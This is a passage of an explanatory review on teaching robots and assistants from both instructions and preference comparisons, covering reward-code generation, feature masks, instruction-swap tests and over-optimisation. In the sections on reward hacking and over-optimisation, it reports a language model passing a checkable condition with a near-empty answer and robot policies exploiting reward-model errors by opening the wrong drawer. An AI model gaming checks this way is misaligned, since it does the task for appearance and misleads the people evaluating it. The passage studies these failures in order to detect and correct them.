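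The third and fourth rows give a better measure of what the choices added. Scores rose by 29% for the Ant, 11% for the Humanoid and 40% for the hand. These are substantial gains from very little information. There are only 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so all the choices together provide at most 27 bits.

#### With real people

Five volunteers then gave real answers on five of the tasks. The final scores, which the paper defines as the best of five runs, were higher than without feedback on all five tasks, although its text reports an improvement on only three. The Humanoid score was 8.39 with feedback and 8.31 without, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. These tests used GPT-4o, while the simulated experiments used GPT-4, so the change of model may explain some of the differences.

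The more interesting test was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", which has no formula for success. GPT-4o's reward functions often led to an agent that raised one leg and then pushed off with the other. This got it off the ground, so it would have passed a simple height test. In the first round, the volunteer instead picked an agent that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the agent was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this result to the best one produced without feedback. They compared only one video from each method, so the vote is better evidence about those two agents than about how reliably the method works.

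The person can answer quickly, but each round takes several hours because it trains six new agents. The method also needs simulator code and behaviour that people can judge from a video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. Results also depend on how varied the first six functions are. If none of them includes the laptop, the person can only pick among agents that ignore it and hope that GPT-4 adds it later. Letting people explain their choices would help, and the researchers suggest this as future work.

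### Letting words select what the reward may depend on

A language model can select which features matter instead of writing the whole reward, leaving people to show how much each one matters. It selects them with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some features and removes the rest.

Suppose five numbers describe each cup video:

| | Speed | Distance from laptop | Distance from person | Uprightness | Height |
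|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow video | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Quick video | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask for "Stay away from the laptop" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference after masking | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who chooses the slow video might dislike speed or like distance from the laptop, and the mask rules out the first explanation.

The mask saves more comparisons as the number of features grows. If a person can like, dislike or ignore each of the five features, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, leaving out the one that ignores everything. Choosing between two videos at a time, a person needs at least eight comparisons to identify one preference, because seven allow only 128 sets of answers. The mask leaves two possibilities, liking or disliking distance from the laptop, and one comparison can distinguish them.

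#### When the mask removes something that matters

Now suppose the person also wants the cup kept upright but didn't say so. The robot shows one attempt with a distance of 1 and an uprightness of 3, and another with a distance of 3 and an uprightness of 1. The second spills the coffee, so the person picks the first.

The masked reward model contains only distance to the laptop, and the preferred attempt was closer, so the model can fit the choice only by rewarding closeness. More comparisons of this kind would push the reward further in the wrong direction. If the two attempts had been equally far from the laptop, the model would have given them equal rewards whatever the person answered. QuickLAP's relevance labels are less risky in this respect, because they leave the old weight of a feature labeled irrelevant almost unchanged instead of removing the feature.

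*Masked IRL* reduces the danger with a soft mask. GPT-4o marks each of the 19 numbers in the scene as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the system adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

total loss = demonstration loss + λ × change in reward caused by the noise

The reward can still depend on a number marked irrelevant if the evidence is strong enough, and λ sets how strong it has to be. If the reward is a weighted sum, the average penalty for using such a number is 0.5 × λ × the size of its weight. Suppose the system added this penalty to the comparison loss for the spilled cup, with the weight of distance fixed at 0.5. With λ = 1, the weight of uprightness would rise to 1.05, and the reward would favour the upright cup. With λ = 4, the weight of uprightness would stay at zero, as it would with a hard mask.

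In simulation, a reward model given the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match one with a soft mask. Hard masks from GPT-4o did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. The experiments used only demonstrations, so it is still unknown how many comparisons masking would save.

The researchers also measured how good the masks were for instructions about a single feature. Some of these instructions were deliberately ambiguous, such as "Stay away", which doesn't say what to avoid. GPT-5 clarified them by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding or approaching.

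| Instruction | Kept numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying removed many irrelevant numbers but didn't reduce the more dangerous error. The masks still dropped about one relevant number in eight. (The paper says that clarification improves every measure, but the last column is slightly lower, a difference that could be chance.)

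#### Finding a preference that nobody stated

In language-guided abstraction, a language model uses the instruction to pick out the relevant parts of a scene. A mask made this way will miss preferences that the instruction leaves out. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to look for those preferences in people's behaviour.

The system first finds two demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction can't explain. For example, a person guides a robot straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes contain and suggests preferences that could explain the difference, with a confidence for each. If most of the confidence is on one preference, such as 0.9 for "avoid electronics" and 0.1 for something else, the system uses that preference. If the confidence is spread out, such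 as 0.25 for each of four preferences, the system asks the person. GPT-4 then marks which objects matter under the chosen preference, and the system blanks out everything else in the image.

The policy learns from these masked images by behavioural cloning, so the method has no reward. In a demonstration on a real four-legged robot, the policy avoided a laptop although its training had included only a drill. In simulation, the method tended to do better than masks based on the instruction alone, but the difference was significant in only four of nine scenarios, and the tests covered only five starting scenes per policy.

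Twelve people also tried correcting the system in two ways, and found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of relevant features. Policies trained with their sentences did better than policies trained on GPT-4's guesses. This makes sense when the preference is personal, because someone's favourite food can't be inferred from a kitchen.

#### Editing the list over time

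People often discover what they want only after watching the robot get it wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that updates the feature list after each spoken or written correction. Suppose someone says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three changes, in this order:

1. It adds a missing feature, distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
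2. It generalises the feature to cover all electronic devices.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then determine the weight of each remaining feature. In seven grid-navigation scenarios, FLEX had these scores, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
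| Only adding features | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Starting with every feature and only removing them | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting the whole list with one prompt | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's three kinds of edit, which partly explains why methods limited to one kind did worse. Tests with sequences of five corrections on a simulated robot arm provide better evidence. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed, while the other methods got worse. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly higher on performance, understanding their intent and avoiding side effects than the method that only adds features. The researchers told participants which preference to teach, so the study didn't test FLEX on personal preferences, a weakness they acknowledge.

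FLEX also ignores the degree expressed in a correction. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" means that distance from the laptop matters and that it should matter more. FLEX uses only the first part, which the robot may already account for. Comparisons could supply the missing information about how much distance should matter.

### Where a misreading enters, and who would notice

A language model can misread the person's words in all these methods, but the mistake ends up in different places.

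| What the model produces | What people provide | Where a misreading ends up | Where a person could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One sentence, or a list of principles, and sometimes answers on doubtful pairs | Thousands of labels | In the trained agent's behaviour, or by checking a sample of labels |
| Reward code | A task description, simulator code and about 49 comparisons | A line of code, or a missing one | In the videos after each round |
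| A list of relevant features | An instruction, plus demonstrations or comparisons | A wrong or missing feature | In the list, or when a situation arises in which the feature matters |

Automatic comparisons require the least human effort but are the hardest to check. If the model consistently treats "beside the laptop" as "touching the laptop", searching for inconsistent labels won't reveal the error. A person checking a sample should therefore judge the pairs before seeing the model's labels.

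People have the most regular chance to catch a mistake with reward code, because they watch the resulting behaviour every few hours. They will easily notice if the agent knocks over the laptop in the video, but they are less likely to notice if it would knock over a second laptop that the video doesn't show.

A feature list is short enough to read, but a missing entry is easy to overlook. A robot will carry an empty cup correctly whether or not uprightness is on the list, and the omission shows only when the cup is full. Showing people two videos that differ only in a feature the mask removed is a more practical test than asking them to review the list. If they clearly prefer one video, the feature should go back on the list.

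Checking all four removed features in the cup example would take four comparisons, plus the one about the laptop. But five comparisons that each vary one feature would reveal the whole preference without a mask, if people could also answer "no difference". A team that wants to use fewer comparisons should check only the features where a mistake would be serious, starting with whether the cup stays upright.

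## Testing whether the agent uses both signals, and how training fails

An agent trained on instructions and preference comparisons can do well on a benchmark while using only one of the two signals. If every training scene with a cup and a laptop came with the instruction "Put the cup beside the laptop", the policy could learn to do that whenever a laptop is present, regardless of the instruction. This failure would show up only when the instruction was different, such as "Put the cup in the sink".

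### The policy ignores the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model twice on the same simulated recordings, once with the instructions and once without them. Averaged over 24 tabletop tasks, the policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the policy without them 44.6%. They then repeated the test on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of tasks:

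| Task set | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene belongs to a single task, so the image alone shows what to do. In the Goal set, several tasks share the same scene, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

The cause is the way people record robot data. An operator usually sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times. The instruction then adds almost nothing to the image, as this inequality shows:

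I(instruction; action | image) ≤ H(instruction | image)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. The limit is 3.3 bits if ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, and zero if the scene always comes with the same instruction. In the second case, training gives the policy no incentive to learn what the words mean.

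The small gap on the 24 tasks shows that a policy can pass this benchmark without instructions. It doesn't prove that the policy with instructions ignored them, and the 97.4% on the Goal set shows that this kind of model can use language when it has to. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct test, which kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. The policy was trained on short movements, such as lowering an object. With the matching image, it moved in the commanded direction in 98% of 100 cases. With a blank image, this fell to 63%, though some of the drop may be because the policy had never seen a blank image. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

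#### What LangForce changes

LangForce adds 64 learned inputs, called action queries, which gather information and pass it to the part of the network that generates movements. The network reads its inputs in order, and each one can use only what came before it. During training, the system therefore processes every example in two orders:

1. Image, queries, instruction. The queries have access only to the image, so this version learns what the robot usually does in such a scene.
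2. Image, instruction, queries. The queries have access to both, and this is the version that controls the robot.

Both versions learn to predict the recorded actions. An extra term rewards actions that make the instruction easier to guess:

log p(instruction | image, action) − log p(instruction | image)

Suppose the image alone gives "open the drawer" a probability of 0.25, and a movement towards the drawer raises it to 0.75. The term is log 3, or about 1.1. If the image alone gives 0.99, the term can't exceed about 0.01, so the policy gains almost nothing by following an instruction that could be guessed from the image.

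The implementation doesn't quite match this formula, because it replaces the action with the queries from the first order. Those queries can't contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks, so the evidence that the method works is stronger than the explanation of why. Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on the 24 tasks, and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a benchmark whose scenes look different from the training recordings. Adding the queries without the two orders gave 57.5%. On a real arm picking up one of four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the unmodified model in 71.

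Lian and colleagues also recommend recording several tasks in each scene, which removes the cause of the problem. Their method is mainly useful for the large amount of existing data that nobody wants to re-record.

### The instruction-swap test

A team can test a reward model with two attempts and two instructions, where each attempt satisfies only one instruction. One video might end with the cup beside the laptop and the other with the cup in the sink. The model should score the first video higher under "Put the cup beside the laptop" and the second higher under "Put the cup in the sink". A model whose scores don't depend on the instruction will score the same video higher both times, so it gets exactly half the answers right.

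The same model could look perfect if it were tested on only one instruction. If the robot happened to move more smoothly in all the laptop videos, a model that rewarded smoothness would score 100 out of 100.

It also helps to count how many pairs have both answers right, as these made-up results show:

| Reward model | Both right | One right | Neither right | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
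| Ignores the instruction | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Guesses every answer | About 25 | About 50 | About 25 | About 100 |
| Uses the instruction on 60 pairs | 60 | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The same test works for a policy. The team starts the policy from the same scene under each instruction and counts how often it does the instructed task. For language models, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a familiar task to distinguish models that can't do the task from models that don't follow the instruction.

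Robometer failed a test of this kind. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to rescore recordings of a robot opening drawers after changing the instruction from the middle drawer to the upper one. Robometer still scored the recordings of the middle drawer higher. The mismatched examples in its training came from different tasks, which are much easier to tell apart than two drawers in one cabinet.

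*TOPReward* (2026) scores each video under 20 instructions and measures the correct instruction's share of the total score. Robometer's share was 0.149, compared with 0.05 for a model that ignores the instruction and 0.420 for the paper's own method. A model that always scored the correct instruction slightly above the others would also have a low share, so the share does not measure accuracy.

#### Changing the words but not the meaning

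A reward model should also give an attempt the same score when the instruction is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a contradiction when a model gave the same recording a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another.

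The hardest paraphrases restated an action as a goal, or a goal as an action. For these, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory answers on 30% of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61% and the larger RoboReward model on 11%. The benchmark uses recordings that RoboReward's developers had compiled, which may have helped their model. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more consistent.

A model that ignores the instruction would never contradict itself here, so a paraphrase test is useful only alongside a swap test.

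#### Testing the preferences

The comparisons need a separate test that uses only attempts that fulfil the instruction. The team can collect people's choices between such attempts and keep some of them out of training. If the model predicts only about half of these correctly, it has learned nothing useful from the comparisons. Some of the test pairs should also separate features that occurred together in training, as the colour swap did for ReCouPLe.

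### The instruction and the preferences conflict

Suppose the instruction is "Put the cup beside the laptop", but people keep preferring videos in which the robot leaves the cup at the far end of the table. The raters may have forgotten the instruction, or the person who gave it may have realised that coffee near a laptop is a bad idea. Either would produce the same choices, so the preference data alone can't distinguish them.

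The system can give the instruction priority, weight the two signals, or ask the person. For example, suppose each attempt has one score for following the instruction and another for how much people like it. The system can give the instruction priority by multiplying the two scores, so an attempt that breaks the instruction gets zero.

| | Cup beside the laptop | Cup at the far end |
|---|---|---|
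| Follows the instruction | 1 | 0 |
| How much people like it | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Instruction has priority | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 30% instruction, 70% preference | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Giving the instruction priority suits limits such as "Don't touch the laptop", which the robot shouldn't break to save a few seconds. LIBERO-PeRM uses a similar rule, counting the preferred grasp only if the placement succeeds. With this rule, though, the robot keeps obeying an instruction the person no longer means. Weighting the two signals lets a strong preference override the instruction, in this case once preferences have more than 59% of the weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and no single choice suits both a strict limit and a casual request.

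#### What happens when only the checkable part counts

Giving the instruction priority also requires measuring all of it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with an added condition that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well without the condition, scoring 9.33 out of 10. With the condition, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

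Training on the check alone makes this worse. The researchers compared it with CALIF, a method that also protects the answer to the request. Before training, the starting model answers each request with and without the condition, and CALIF measures how likely each answer is under the request alone. These two values set a range. An answer that passes every check then earns:

- 1 point if it is less likely than the range, which suggests that it neglects the request
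- 1.1 points if it is within the range
- 0 points if it is more likely than the range

The last rule is there because rewarding likelihood directly taught models to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict.

| Training, averaged over five model settings | Conditions met | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward for the checks only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

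CALIF kept the quality of the answers but lost more than half of the improvement in meeting conditions. Whether that is a good trade depends on the user. GPT-5.6 Sol, not people, scored the quality, so the scores may miss things users care about.

#### How much to trust the words

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI assistants with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings. But people who said they valued a general quality didn't give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text measure of it. They did favour models that other people rated highly for that quality, so they may have meant something the text measure missed.

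This suggests that the agent should trust a specific request more than a general one when the request conflicts with the person's choices. It should need strong evidence to override "Keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop", but it should rely much more on the person's choices to interpret "Be careful".

There is less evidence on direct contradictions. QuickLAP handled one driver whose words contradicted their steering, but Abi Nader and colleagues list the lack of a formal test of contradictory input as a limitation of their study. It is therefore unclear how priority, weighting and asking would compare on the same conflicts. Asking makes most sense when a mistake would be serious or the same conflict keeps coming up. A question such as "Do you still want the cup beside the laptop?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer can update the instruction for every later attempt.

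### Training exploits errors in the reward model

Every reward model makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the highest score. If ten attempts are equally good but the reward model overrates some and underrates others, the most overrated attempt scores highest, and training makes the policy produce more like it.

At first this does little harm, because the scores still separate good attempts from bad ones. Later, most of the remaining differences in score are errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true reward. It cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. The gold reward rose as the policy moved away from its starting behaviour, then declined. Training directly on comparisons without a separate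 reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

#### When success and failure rise together

With instructions, over-optimisation can be harder to spot because the success rate may keep rising. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted how often it succeeded and how often it failed but opened the upper drawer further.

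| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. It had looked reliable because the figure across all failures was 85%, but most of those failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to score.

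To explain the result, the researchers use a standard formula for training that penalises moving away from the starting policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the score of an attempt and β is the strength of the penalty. A simplified calculation with β = 0.5, treating every attempt as if it had the average score of its group, shows what happens:

| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score | Predicted share after training |
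|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

The agent opens both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often because both outcomes score above the overall average of 0.32. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it doesn't score higher than opening the right one.

#### A check before training

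Before training, the team can therefore record one set of attempts by the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If the average score for wrong-object failures is above the overall average, training will probably make them more common.

Wrong-object failures have to be compared with the attempts they would replace. In a second task, the robot stacked one of two cubes and chose between them mainly by position, so the researchers compared wrong-cube stacks with right-cube stacks. They predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The check gave the correct prediction in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction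 before training.

They also repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts back any object that the instruction doesn't name and renders the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing happened. On a real robot arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training and 8.3% for the starting policy. Their success rate was 18.3%, about the same as the 17.5% for ordinary Robometer training.

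The repair needs a simulator, and it wouldn't help if the robot opened the correct drawer too roughly. Training less aggressively only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. For new reward models, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

During training, the team should separately measure whether the agent succeeds, follows its instructions and behaves as preferred, without using the reward model. The success rate alone would have made the Robometer run look like straightforward progress.

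### People disagree

If raters split evenly over the two cup videos, a single reward model has no way to serve both groups. Learning a separate reward for each person requires many answers from everyone. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, take a middle course with PREC, which learns one reward for each group of similar users:

1. A network learns from everyone's recordings to predict how the robot's state will change. This step uses no preference labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it.
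2. The system places each user in the group whose reward model best explains their labels of "good" and "bad".
3. Each group's reward model trains on its members' labels. Other users' labels also count a little, which stops a small group's reward model from depending on a handful of answers.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3, then trains one policy for each group.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. They measured average satisfaction, satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users, and an average that penalises inequality. With three or five groups and no labelling mistakes, PREC beat both a single shared policy and individual policies on all three measures for every robot. This largely held when 16% or 28% of the labels were wrong.

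PREC's test users were programs that weighed three qualities, such as stability and speed, and the robots received no instructions. The test therefore left out an important source of disagreement between real people, which is how they interpret an instruction. If several raters thought "beside the laptop" meant touching it, PREC might put them in their own group and train a robot to repeat their misreading.

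Language could help separate raters' misreadings of an instruction from differences in taste. The team can first ask raters whether each attempt did what the instruction said, and then which attempt they prefer. If raters disagree on the first question, they probably understood the instruction differently. If they disagree only on the second, the difference is more likely one of taste. The team can also clarify the instruction and ask again, which should reduce any disagreement caused by a misreading.

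This procedure is reasonable, but it lacks evidence. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people cared about features such as length, and people's written requests reflected some of these differences. But with a median of six conversations per person, information about individuals improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved it by 1.11. The study also offers little help in detecting misread instructions, because participants wrote their own prompts.

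### Comparing methods fairly

A method that uses both words and choices can look better simply because people spent more time on it. A fair test gives each method the same number of human minutes, including time spent reading guidelines, watching videos and preparing data. Collecting the same number of answers for each method doesn't guarantee equal time, since at the typing and answering speeds estimated earlier, an hour is enough for about 138 comments or 900 comparisons. In the toast experiment, matching the number of answers gave the baseline that used overall choices more human time than Freeform Preference Learning.

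The team should also remove each signal in turn and train the agent again. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither signal, 50% with instructions only, 40% with comparisons only and 52% with both. Adding instructions to comparisons raised success by 12 points, but adding comparisons to instructions raised it by only two. Retraining without a signal shows whether it was useful, while removing or changing it after training shows whether the finished agent depends on it. The test after training should include scenes where the correct action isn't obvious from the image, as LangForce illustrates.

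Simulated teachers are useful for developing a method because they are cheap and can give feedback indefinitely. But they tend to name exactly the features that the reward uses. QuickLAP's language-only version, for example, matched the full system with simulated teachers but not with non-expert drivers. The final test should therefore involve people teaching their own preferences, not ones researchers assigned them.

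Finally, the test needs instructions that nobody used while developing the system. New wordings test whether the agent recognises a familiar request, and new objects and goals test whether it understands an unfamiliar one. Lian and colleagues asked a real robot to put a block in a box. With familiar colours, LangForce succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the unmodified model in 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did much worse with a colour missing from training, where LangForce succeeded in 9 trials and the unmodified model in 2. Equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time.

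### Checklist

- Score pairs of attempts under two instructions with opposite right answers, and count the pairs with both right.
- Reword the instructions and check that the scores stay the same.
- Test the preferences on pairs of successful attempts that people have ranked.
- Before training, check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace.
- During training, track success, broken instructions and preferred behaviour separately, without using the reward model.
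- Decide which instructions are strict limits, and ask the person when a costly conflict comes up.
- Ask raters whether an attempt followed the instruction before asking which one they prefer.
- Compare methods at equal human minutes, with each signal removed in turn, using real teachers and fresh instructions.
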